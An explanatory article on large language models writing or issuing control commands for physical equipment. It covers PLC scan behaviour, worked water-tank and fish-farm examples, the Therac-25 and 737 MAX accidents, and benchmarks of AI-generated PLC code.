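# AI-written and AI-issued control of physical devices: safety, assurance and oversight

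## Sensors, actuators and the places where AI enters control

A control system measures something physical and then acts on it. A thermostat does this for the temperature of one room, while a refinery's control system does it for thousands of flows, pressures and temperatures. For decades, a small computer has usually chosen the next action by running a program that a person wrote. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text and code on request, now write some of these programs. In a few cases, a model chooses the commands itself while the equipment runs.

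Engineers call this kind of equipment operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to factories, power grids, building automation, transport systems and the electronics that control who gets through a door. Unlike office computers, all of these have program logic that directly affects the physical world.

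### The control loop

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a reading that a program can use. For example, a pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank can output the water's depth as a voltage. An actuator turns a program's output into a physical effect. Pumps, valves, heaters, motors and locks are all actuators. The controller is the computer that runs the program, connecting the sensors to the actuators. The plant is the equipment and process that the controller acts on, and it can be as small as an aquarium. The setpoint is the value that the controller should reach or hold, such as 21 °C or a depth of 1.5 metres.

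The control loop is the cycle that joins these parts. The controller reads its sensors, computes a command from the readings and the setpoint, and sends that command to the actuators. Then it reads the sensors again, by which time the plant has changed. The cycle time depends on the plant, and NIST gives a range from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so that one loop may hold a room's temperature by choosing how hot the radiator water should be, and a second loop at the boiler uses that water temperature as its setpoint.

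### A tank with numbers

Take a water tank with vertical sides and a floor area of 0.5 square metres. A pump fills it at 5 litres a second. The pump should stop at a level of 1.5 m, and the rim is at 1.8 m. Five litres is 0.005 cubic metres, so in one second the level rises by

0.005 m³ ÷ 0.5 m² = 0.01 m

which is 1 cm. Filling the tank from empty to 1.5 m takes 150 seconds and 750 litres.

The water will not come to rest at exactly 1.5 m, because two delays stand in the way. The program reads the level only once a second. If the water passes 1.5 m just after a reading, almost a full second goes by before the next one, and the level climbs by up to another centimetre. The pump then runs on for 4 seconds after the stop command. Counting that run-on at the full 5 litres a second, it adds 4 cm. The highest level the water can reach is therefore

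1.50 m + 0.01 m + 0.04 m = 1.55 m

If a reading happens to fall just as the water reaches 1.5 m, the peak is 1.54 m. Either way, at least 25 cm remain below the rim, enough for another 125 litres. The calculation assumes that nobody draws water off in the meantime; doing so would only lower the peak. A level of 1.55 m is normal here and not a sign of a fault. To keep the water from ever passing 1.5 m, an engineer would send the stop command at 1.45 m.

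A plain timer that ran the pump for 150 seconds would also bring an empty tank to about the right level, without a level reading. Engineers call this open-loop control, in which the output follows a fixed setting and the controller receives no information about the result. If the tank already held 75 cm of water, the level would reach the rim after 105 seconds, with 45 seconds of pumping still to go. A closed-loop controller can fill the half-full tank correctly because it uses the level reading to determine when to stop the pump. This works only as long as the reading is right and the program responds to it correctly.

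### How a controller runs its program

The simplest controller for such a tank is a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, some memory and a row of electrical connections called pins. Hobbyists buy them on small circuit boards, and manufacturers build them into washing machines and cars. The program on the chip is its firmware. Typically, a short start-up part runs once when the power comes on and sets which pins are inputs and which are outputs. A loop then repeats until the power goes off. For the tank, each pass of the loop reads the voltage from the level sensor, converts it to metres, compares the result with 1.5, switches the pump's pin on or off, and waits for the rest of the second. The pin cannot supply enough current for a pump, so it controls a relay, an electrically operated switch that turns the pump on and off.

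A simple chip runs this loop without an operating system, so the loop repeats once a second only because the programmer worked out the timing. If somebody later adds a display update that takes two seconds, the readings come two seconds apart and the allowance for a late reading grows from 1 cm to 2 cm, even though the new code doesn't mention the pump.

Factories and utilities mostly use a sturdier machine, the programmable logic controller (PLC). Car makers adopted the first ones around 1970 to replace cabinets of hard-wired relays, which electricians had to rewire whenever the production process changed. Millions of PLCs are now in daily use, from car assembly to water treatment, according to *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025). Engineers write PLC programs on an ordinary computer, using the manufacturer's software, then download them to the controller.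 A common language is Structured Text, which looks much like Pascal, an older teaching language. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines Structured Text, but each manufacturer has its own dialect. Kersting and colleagues note that a timer written for a Siemens controller will not compile (translate into a form the machine can run) on a Mitsubishi one.

A PLC works through its program in scans. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the company's S7-1500 controllers, divides each scan into five steps:

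1. The operating system starts a clock.
2. The processor reads the inputs and copies their values into a table in memory.
3. The processor runs the program, which takes its input values from that table and puts its results in a second table.
4. The processor copies the second table to the output modules, and these switch the actual pumps and valves.
5. The operating system checks how long the scan took, restarts the clock, and the next scan begins.

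In the manual's example, a scan takes between 7 and 12 milliseconds. The controller also enforces an upper limit, which is 150 milliseconds by default. When a scan exceeds the limit, the controller calls an error routine that the engineer can write. If no routine is loaded, or if the scan is still unfinished at twice the limit, the processor stops running the program. The bare loop on a microcontroller has no such check unless somebody adds one.

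These times hardly matter for the tank. A PLC with a 10-millisecond scan would read the level about a hundred times a second instead of once, and the allowance for a late reading would shrink from 1 cm to 0.1 mm. The pump's run-on would still add 4 cm, so the water would peak at about 1.54 m instead of 1.55 m.

The order of the statements matters a good deal more. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, point out that an assignment early in a scan can affect the statements after it in the same scan. Here are two lines of Structured Text for the tank, with a start button for the operator:

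```
IF StartButton THEN Pump := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Level >= 1.5 THEN Pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

If the operator is still holding the button down when the water reaches 1.5 m, the first line sets the pump to on and the second sets it to off. Only the final value goes to the output at the end of the scan, so the pump stops. With the two lines swapped, the pump stays on for as long as the button is held down. Both versions compile, and they behave identically whenever the operator releases the button before the water reaches 1.5 m.

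People used to ordinary scripts may miss that the variable `Pump` keeps its value from the previous scan unless a line changes it. If the button is up and the level is below 1.5 m, neither line does anything, so the pump keeps running after the operator releases the button. What a PLC program does now can depend on what happened many scans ago, so nobody can judge it from a single set of inputs.

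### Where a model can come in

Some uses of AI on sensor data are monitoring rather than control. Suppose a model receives a week of level readings from the tank and writes a note to the maintenance crew saying that the pump used to run on for four seconds and now runs on for five. The note has no direct effect on the pump. NIST makes the same distinction for monitoring systems in general, which typically have no direct connection between sensors and actuators and rely on a human to analyse the values. For instance, somebody in a control centre sees a high temperature reading from a server room and switches on a spare air conditioner.

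Much of the AI in industrial plants seems to be of this sort. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives examples for each layer of a plant, from field devices to the business network. Many of the examples are predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert an operator, or forecast when a machine will need maintenance. Language models typically sit at the top layer, in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

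AI enters control when a model's output ends up driving an actuator. In the mildest arrangement, the model only writes control code. An engineer might describe a tank, have the model write a dozen lines, then read and test them before downloading them to the programmable logic controller (PLC). The PLC then runs the same lines on every scan without the model, whether or not they are correct, and anyone with access can read them.

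Automation companies now offer AI tools that write control code. Schneider Electric, a French maker of industrial controls, has a coding assistant that draws on the company's own tested PLC libraries. Experts review the generated logic, and the company describes the result as "not autonomous AI coding". Kersting and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer and at Mitsubishi Electric built an assistant that compiles its code inside the chat window and feeds any compiler errors back to the model for up to three attempts. Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026 after trials with more than 100 companies in 19 countries (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). According to Siemens, the agent breaks a task into steps, carries them out in the engineering software, checks its results against the project's requirements and repeats until the work is ready for an engineer's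 review. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, so they are better evidence that the practice exists than of how common or how good it is. *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Mező and Jacsó, 2026) still found the field at an early stage, with cautious implementation.

An agent, meaning a model that software has connected to tools such as a compiler, can write the code, install it, watch what happens and install a revised version. On the tank, an agent might install its first program, find a peak of 1.55 m in the record, lower the stop threshold to 1.45 m and install the program again. A person may read the new version that afternoon or may never read it. The model could be the same one the careful engineer used, except that it now installs the code itself.

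*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest industrial description of this cycle, and its tool is already in use at the robot maker KUKA. The agent loads a test copy of its program into a running PLC environment, forces the inputs to chosen values, reads the outputs and rewrites the code if they are wrong. It gets two repair attempts for each required check, and any edit cancels all the earlier passes. The agent does all this on a test copy, and engineers still lead the commissioning, the work of bringing the real plant into service. Siemens now describes its own agent in bolder terms. In a June press release, *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026), it says the tool "independently designs, programs, and monitors automation tasks". This goes further than the April description, in which an engineer still had a review to do, but the wording doesn't specify who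 installs the result. Installation is a much smaller step for a hobbyist, whose coding agent can compile firmware on a laptop and upload it to a microcontroller over a USB cable with the same typed commands a person would use.

AI is most closely connected to the plant when a model controls it live. Every second or every minute, software sends the current level to the model, and the model returns a command to turn the pump on or off, so nobody writes the pumping decision in advance. In a variant, the model works one loop further out and sets the setpoint, while an ordinary PLC program runs the pump. This is also live control, because the setpoint reaches the plant with no person in between.

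Live control is much harder to review than AI-written code. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input does not always produce the same response. When a model writes code for people to install, reviewers check a text that no longer changes. Under live control, the randomness can affect every command, so a good answer at 1.5 m on Monday does not guarantee the same answer at 1.5 m on Tuesday.

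Industry already uses a modest form of live AI control. CISA reports that some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained predictive models for jobs such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. These models are far simpler than language models, and their makers train them for one task. Examples of language models controlling equipment live are fewer and more domestic. In one, Anthropic's model Claude has run the growing equipment for a tomato plant.

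## Why an error in control code usually costs more than an error in analysis

An error in control code is usually worse than an error in analysis, for five separate reasons. Analysis here means any output that a person reads and may then act on, such as a report, a chart or a forecast. A model that misjudges the level in a tank may cause an overflow if the mistake is in the line of code that stops the pump, whereas the same mistake in a note to the maintenance crew only makes the note wrong. Each reason has exceptions, and they are serious enough that "physical" against "digital" is a poor way to separate the more serious errors from the less serious ones.

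### Five reasons, with their exceptions

Someone reads an analysis before it has any physical effect, so there is a chance to catch errors. If a report lists 9,000 litres in a tank that holds 900, somebody will probably notice before acting on the figure. A relay closes within milliseconds of a wrong command, which leaves no time for anyone to intervene.

The reader of a report is a safeguard only if he or she can tell when a number is wrong, and a person who has seen two hundred correct reports tends to stop checking. An engineer often reviews control code before it goes onto the controller. This is harder than checking a finished result, because the engineer has to work out what a dozen lines will do in situations that haven't come up yet, such as an operator holding down the start button just as the water reaches 1.5 m. When a model controls a device live, normally nobody reviews its commands.

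Physical effects can also be hard to undo. Correcting a formula fixes a wrong total, but correcting control code doesn't repair a burnt-out motor or a crushed hand. Many purely digital actions are just as final. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of deleted files, sent emails and completed payments, which no filter can reverse afterwards. Many physical effects, meanwhile, are temporary. If a faulty program heats a room to 23 °C instead of 21 °C, the room cools down once somebody fixes the program, and only a little gas is wasted.

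An error in control code can also grow through feedback, because each pass of the control loop starts from what the last one did to the plant. For example, a heating program with its comparison reversed switches the heater on whenever the room is above 21 °C. This warms the room further, making the heater less likely ever to switch off. A wrong row in a spreadsheet does not change what the next row measures. Li and colleagues describe the same feedback in software agents, whose actions change the files and databases they later read.

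But feedback is also the main reason control works. It corrects for many errors in the plant, such as a pump that delivers 10 percent less than the engineer expected, and for some errors in the program. It can't correct for a wrong sensor reading, and if the program responds in the wrong direction, each pass through the loop makes the error worse. Errors in analysis can also compound, because this month's bad forecast may become the baseline for next month's.

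One faulty program may run on thousands of devices. If a manufacturer sends a bad firmware update to 10,000 heaters overnight, all of them are faulty by morning. Unlike worn parts, which fail one by one, copies of the same code can all fail under the same condition, such as the first night below freezing. However, errors in spreadsheet templates spread just as easily, and faults in a large fleet come to light sooner, provided that someone receives the reports and puts them together. A fault that appears once in 1,000 days on a single device appears about ten times a day among 10,000, and one corrected update repairs them all.

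Finally, a control command can fail by coming too late. Stopping the pump is correct when the water stands at 1.5 m but useless once it is running over the rim. Here too, the contrast with analysis is not sharp, because analysis can also have deadlines. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that does not control the machine, but searches old maintenance records while it is failing. If the search is slow, a small problem can become a major one before the answer arrives. And some control loops, such as the one that ventilates a greenhouse on a mild day, can wait several minutes without harm.

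### Process safety time

Safety engineers have a name for the deadline. Process safety time, in the glossary entry EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if no safety function steps in. (A safety function is a separate function whose only job is to bring the plant to a safe state or keep it there.) For the tank, suppose that the program misses the stop at 1.5 m and the pump keeps running. The rim is at 1.8 m and the level rises by 1 cm a second:

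(1.8 m − 1.5 m) ÷ 0.01 m/s = 30 s

Water comes over the rim 30 seconds after the missed stop. Because the pump runs on for 4 seconds after a stop command, the last command that can keep the water in comes 26 seconds after the missed one, when the level is 1.76 m. The international standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, makes the same allowance by measuring the time up to the moment by which the corrective action has to be complete.

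A person or device monitoring for danger often has much less time to respond than the figure given. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee for IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, explained why in a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, using the example of a chemical reactor whose coolant pump fails. The time is counted from the pump failure, but the coolant keeps moving for a while. Then heat has to build up, the temperature has to leave its normal range, and the metal pocket around the sensor has to warm through. Minutes of the available time may pass before the safety function has anything to react to.

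The tank shows the same effect. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 0.5 m while the tank is filling. The level is then 1.3 m below the rim, so the process safety time is 130 seconds. A float switch at 1.7 m, wired to cut off the pump, would close only after 120 seconds. That leaves 10 seconds, and the pump's run-on takes 4. Marszal calls the usable remainder the maximum equipment response time, and his committee was planning to replace process safety time with it in the standard's requirement on response times. His firm usually starts with a total of 10 seconds, allowing one for the sensor, one for the computer and eight for the valve, since large valves close slowly.

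### One wrong conversion, in a report and in a pump

A made-up case shows how the reasons combine. A fish farm runs 200 litres of fresh water a minute into a rearing tank that holds 12,000 litres. The flow meter reports litres, but whoever wrote the code, a person or a model, mistook the readings for US gallons and multiplied by 3.785 to convert them, so the program uses a flow of 757 litres a minute.

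Suppose first that the line is in the script that produces the monthly report. For a 30-day month, the report should show 8,640 cubic metres of water, but it shows 32,702. The manager opens it on the third of the next month, sees that consumption appears to have nearly quadrupled with the same pump, and writes to the technician, who deletes the multiplication and runs the script again. The stored readings were right, so the new report is right too. The error lasted a few days and took up perhaps an hour of work. A less attentive manager might have ordered almost four times the usual amount of disinfectant, which would have tied up some money and shelf space.

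Now put the line in the program that doses the disinfectant. The target is 1 milligram per litre, so the dosing pump should add 200 milligrams a minute. It adds 757. If the water mixes well and the disinfectant doesn't break down, the concentration after *t* minutes, in milligrams per litre, is

c(t) = 3.785 − 2.785 × e^(−t/60)

where 60 minutes is the time that the inflow takes to deliver one tankful. The concentration starts at 1 and levels off near 3.8. Assume that the fish can stand 2. The water passes that level after 27 minutes.

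The technician installs the program at five in the afternoon, goes home, and returns at seven the next morning to find dead fish. Correcting the line takes him no longer than it did in the report, but there he could rerun the analysis, and running the corrected program won't bring back the fish.

The fish died because the water became lethal in 27 minutes and the error went unnoticed for 14 hours. Feedback played no part, because the dosing pump doesn't alter the flow reading, so the dose was steadily wrong. The number of devices didn't matter either. A probe in the tank with an alarm at 1.5 milligrams per litre would have gone off after about 12 minutes, leaving 15 for somebody to switch off the dosing pump. The code would still have been wrong, but the farm would have lost only an evening.

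### Therac-25

Investigators have documented two accidents with control software in enough detail to test the five reasons against them. People specified and wrote the software in both cases, and no AI was involved.

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company. Five of the machines were in clinics in the United States and six were in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients at four clinics. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed these accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

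The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient at nearly full strength. The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of that hardware and relied largely on software checks.

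On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds. The program took about that long to set the machine's magnets, and a flaw in the code made it miss edits during most of that time. So the turntable went to its electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software apparently had no check that compared the two.

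The screen showed that the beam was ready. When the operator switched it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 dose units out of the 202 she had requested. The machine often paused, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she always did. The prescription was for 180 rads, then the unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months later. On 11 April the same thing happened to another man at the same clinic, and he died on 1 May. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the trigger by working through the edit with the operator and practising until he could type it fast enough to reproduce the malfunction.

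The operator was reading the machine's display, but she couldn't catch the error because the display was false. The intense beam had saturated the chambers that measure the dose, and saturated chambers read low. A larger overdose therefore produced a smaller reading, which encouraged her to give a second dose. The machine did shut itself off, but too late to prevent the harm, because its software waited for three high pulses in a row before cutting the beam, which took 0.3 seconds.

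The Therac-20 offers something close to a controlled comparison with the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he traced the trouble to the same bug. Students edit in odd ways, and some of their edits set the machine up wrongly, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off. The programming error that killed people on the Therac-25 only blew fuses on the Therac-20, which suggests that the danger of faulty control code also depends on the protections in the hardware.

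Only eleven Therac-25 machines were in the fleet, and accidents at one site gave the others little warning. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it had investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario, the summer before. Official channels were little better. Government auditors cited by Leveson and Turner found that the US medical-device regulator heard of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that cut the beam after a single high pulse, whatever the software did. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, found that software was still replacing hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

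### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS. When the angle became too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

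On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and nobody caught the error. The next morning the aircraft took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board and crashed into the sea. The flight log in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists 17 MCAS activations in just over four minutes. Each time, the captain used the electric trim to bring the nose back up, but this also reset MCAS, which could push the nose down again 5 seconds later.

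The captain countered the activations and then handed control to the first officer. One 8-second activation lowered the stabilizer setting from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations lowered it more. The force on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft kept descending.

The argument from feedback applies fully here. With a working sensor, pushing the nose down lowers the reading until the system stops pushing. The faulty sensor still read 18 degrees when the sensor on the other side read minus 3. The loop was therefore acting on false information about the aircraft, and the insufficient corrections added up.

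The pilots were the intended protection, so safety depended on how quickly they could work out what was wrong. KNKT reported that Boeing's assessment assumed a correct response within 3 seconds. The crew who had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before began pulling on the column that quickly, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They then switched off the electric trim and reached Jakarta safely. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, also after a false angle-of-attack reading, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

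MCAS moved the stabilizer when its input was high, as Boeing had specified, so the failure did not require a coding error like the one in the Therac-25's editing routine. Leveson and Turner observed in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from gaps in the software's requirements, and only a few from coding errors. Reviewers who check AI-written code only against its specification would miss a fault in the specification itself.

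Neither story shows how often errors in control code end badly. Investigators write long reports about the errors that kill people, and Borger's fuses would probably have stayed a local nuisance if nobody had died in Texas. The word "usually" therefore rests on the mechanisms, and in some cases they make an error in analysis the more harmful one.

### Hard cases, and a better test

A spreadsheet that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight is an analysis, but if the nurse who gives the injection has no other source for the dose, a misplaced decimal point harms the patient as surely as it would in an infusion pump. The same is true of an error in a weekly report that recommends a boiler setpoint, if the operator enters the setpoint without checking it.

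Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS was also an analysis, and few errors in control code have done as much harm as the error in it. The assessment rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and at that level the rules did not require the more rigorous studies of how the system could fail. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, and never by the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed. The tests also did not include a false sensor reading.

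A command that deletes a database behaves like an actuator in every respect that matters here, even though its effect is digital. It takes effect as soon as it runs, before any reader can catch the mistake. Recovery may take a morning if there is a backup from the night before, but without a backup the data are lost. A simple contrast that treats digital errors as minor and physical ones as serious would therefore misclassify this case.

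An error in control code can have a physical effect, such as switching on a lamp at the wrong time. On a porch, this wastes a little electricity until someone turns the lamp off, but the same program in a photographer's darkroom would ruin the film.

Some analytical errors do their damage slowly because nobody finds them. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy and even x-rayed her heating pad. The clinic's physicist later wrote that AECL's figure was part of the reason they didn't believe she had been overdosed. They recognised the overdose 14 months later, in February 1987, after the machine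 had injured a second patient there.

Three questions sort these cases better than the contrast between control and analysis. How severe is the worst result that could plausibly follow from the error? Can anyone reverse it, and at what price? And will a person or a device find the error and stop it in time? The last question comes down to an inequality:

time to detection + time to correction < time to harm

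Even a grave error in control code may do little harm if it can be caught in time. Otherwise, the harm depends on how severe and reversible the effects are, multiplied by the number of devices or decisions that share the error. An error in the fish farm's monthly report can easily be caught in time. An error in the dosing pump's code can be caught in time only if the pump has a probe, and an error in the dose spreadsheet only if somebody recalculates the number before the injection.

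An error in control code is more likely than an error in analysis to cause harm before it is detected, because the plant determines the time to harm, often seconds or minutes, while detection depends on who or what is watching. The severity of the harm depends on the site as much as on the program. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* reports that, according to a note in the standard, whether a hazardous event causes harm depends on what is exposed to it and on whether the people there can get away.

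The water tank has a time to harm of 30 seconds, which is too short for a technician to arrive from another building. On a concrete floor with a drain, that hardly matters, because a spill would only waste some clean water and take a few minutes to mop up. If there were an electrical cabinet under the tank, the plant would need something that reliably stops the pump within those 30 seconds, even though the code and the pump would be the same.

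## What counts as correct for an AI-written PLC program

Both orders of the tank's two lines compile, but only one of them stops the pump while an operator holds down the start button. So when somebody reports that a model wrote correct PLC code, it matters what they checked. Published tests rest on four different claims:

- The program compiles.
- The program satisfies stated properties, for example that the pump is off at the end of every scan in which the level reads 1.5 m or more.
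- The program's outputs match those of a trusted reference program at every scan.
- The plant finishes its task without breaking a safety rule.

Only the claim about the plant concerns the water itself. The other claims are easier to check, but none of them implies the plant claim. The two lines, in the right order, satisfy the pump property for every possible reading. But if the level sensor sticks at 0.5 m, the water still goes over the rim, because the property concerns the variable `Level`, not the actual level. Comparison with a reference program won't reveal this problem if the engineer who wrote the reference relied on the same sensor. A model's program could match the reference at every scan, and both would let the water overflow.

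### Programs that compile

Early work mostly counted programs that compile. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline from the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens in which a language model plans a program and writes it in Structured Text. A compiler and a formal checker then check the program for errors, and the model repairs those they find. The reported "generation success rate", which rose from 47% to 72%, is the share of 40 test files that compiled. In the best configuration, 29 compiled, with one attempt at each file.

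Fakih and colleagues tested more than whether the code compiled. They asked PLC programmers to score its correctness from 1 to 10, and GPT-4's average rose from 2.25 to 7.75 with the pipeline. They also ran one program on a miniature factory, where it operated a small automated warehouse. The models they used are now outdated, but later systems have kept the cycle of writing, checking and repairing code.

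*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided this cycle among several cooperating agents. *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system that writes programs in particular manufacturers' dialects, and its comparison with other systems shows that the early success rates are hardly comparable. Its developers reran LLM4PLC without the human steps and with a limit of three rounds. They could not rerun Agents4PLC because its makers had not released enough detail, so they could only compare their own results with the published ones.

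### Programs that satisfy stated properties

A test runs a program on inputs that someone chose, while a model checker works through every input and internal state that its model of the program allows. The checker either proves that a property holds or finds a case that breaks it. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) presents the model checker that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, developed for its PLCs, including those in safety systems. In the tank example, a model checker would quickly find the case of the held-down button, which a tester might not think of.

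A program can satisfy a property and still be wrong. One that never starts the pump satisfies the rule that the pump is off at 1.5 m, so the engineer needs a second property that requires the pump to run when somebody presses start. Writing a complete set of properties is hard even for specialists. When Tu and colleagues reused the 117 tasks from Agents4PLC to test SemaPLC, PLC engineers first audited the properties and found faults in 43 of the tasks. Later review corrected wrong constants, contradictions, duplicates and properties that no program could violate.

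Following Agents4PLC, Tu and colleagues counted a program as passing if it satisfied at least 80 percent of its properties. A program with ten properties can therefore break two and still pass, even if one of them is the rule that stops the pump.

The checker also cannot evaluate some programs. In a separate set of programs written with SemaPLC, 32 used a standard on-delay timer, and the checker did not decide any of their 174 properties. Timers are common in control code. This scoring counts an undecided property as unsatisfied, so a correct program with a timer can fail too.

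### Outputs that match at every scan

CycleBench, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests behaviour instead. They collected existing Structured Text programs, mostly from public code repositories and earlier benchmarks, and gave each a specification in ordinary language. Two PLC engineers reviewed the specifications against the programs. The benchmark has 301 tasks and uses the original programs as hidden references. The test software runs a model's program and the reference with the same inputs, starting values and clock, and compares every declared output after each scan. The tests cover 684 scenarios and 61,424 scans in total.

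Eight models attempted every task in four ways: directly from the specification, and through adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong somewhere. The gap between the compile rate and the pass rate was wider for longer programs. When models wrote directly from the specification, the gap was under 4 percentage points for tasks whose reference program has at most 20 lines, and 24 points for tasks whose reference program has more than 80. Fewer than half of the direct attempts at these longest tasks passed.

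A higher compilation rate did not guarantee more correct programs. The adapted LLM4PLC produced programs that compiled 90.53% of the time, compared with 84.93% for direct generation, but slightly fewer of its programs passed (74.42% versus 74.63%). Compiler feedback apparently turned many programs that could not run into programs that ran but were wrong.

One of these errors is easy to follow by hand. A shift register is a row of stored bits that all move one place along when a signal arrives. Here there are four, Q0 to Q3, and a new bit D0 enters at Q0. At scan 11 all four bits are 1. At scan 12 a shift signal arrives with D0 = 0, so the row should change from 1111 to 0111. The reference program starts from the far end, while the one that GPT-4o wrote starts from the near end:

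| Step | Reference | Q0–Q3 afterwards | GPT-4o's program | Q0–Q3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1111 | | 1111 |
| 1 | Q3 := Q2 | 1111 | Q0 := D0 | 0111 |
| 2 | Q2 := Q1 | 1111 | Q1 := Q0 | 0011 |
| 3 | Q1 := Q0 | 1111 | Q2 := Q1 | 0001 |
| 4 | Q0 := D0 | 0111 | Q3 := Q2 | 0000 |

GPT-4o's program happens to hold the right answer after its first line. But each later line copies a bit that the previous line has overwritten, so the new 0 reaches every bit in the row within one scan. The outputs stay wrong through scan 13. At scan 14 a reset sets all four bits to 0 in both programs, and their outputs match from then on.

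Suppose the bits mark faulty bottles at four places on a conveyor, and a 1 in Q3 fires an arm that knocks the bottle off. With 0111 the arm fires at scan 12, but with 0000 it doesn't, and a faulty bottle stays on the conveyor. The reset makes the two programs agree again, but it doesn't remove the faulty bottle.

A tester who compared the outputs only at scans 11 and 14 would see no difference. To find out how often this happens, Chen and colleagues took 157 programs that ran to the end with wrong outputs and checked only some of the recorded scans. Checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last of each scenario, missed 34 of the 157 programs, or 21.66%. Depending on where the count of five started, the number missed ranged from 19 to 44. Checking only the final scan missed 98. In 144 of the 157 programs, the outputs agreed again at some point after an error, so whether a tester who checks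 occasionally finds the error depends a good deal on which scans they check.

The most common faults were in how programs update their outputs, as in the shift register. Arithmetic and boundary errors came next, followed by timing errors. In one timing error, a program for a motion-controlled light called its timer before passing it the current sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late, a delay nobody would notice in a corridor. Three of the 157 failures were only numerical disagreements, such as rounding. Requiring a match at every scan is therefore stricter than what many plants require, and the number of mismatches does not show how many hazards there are.

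The requirement is also too weak in one respect. The inputs come from a list prepared in advance, so a program's mistakes don't affect its later inputs as they would in a real plant.

### A plant that responds

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, put a simulated plant behind the program. Their benchmark, also from October 2026, repeats three calculations at every scan:

(Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ; Δt)

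Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, Yₜ, θₜ, Δt)

Xₜ₊₁ = H(Pₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

In the first line, the program uses its inputs X and the values C kept from the last scan to produce the outputs Y and new values to keep. F computes how the plant's state P changes over the scan interval Δt under those outputs. H turns the new state into the next sensor readings. θ stands for outside conditions, such as an operator pressing a button.

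For the water tank, P includes the true level and whether the pump is still running after being switched off, X includes the level reading, and Y is the command to the pump. If the program reads 1.49 m and leaves the pump on, F raises the water by 1 cm in the next second and H gives a reading of 1.50 m. The program then switches the pump off, but F keeps raising the water for four more seconds. A stuck sensor would be a fault in H, which would keep giving a reading of 0.5 m whatever the true level. CycleBench uses only the first line, with a prepared list in place of X.

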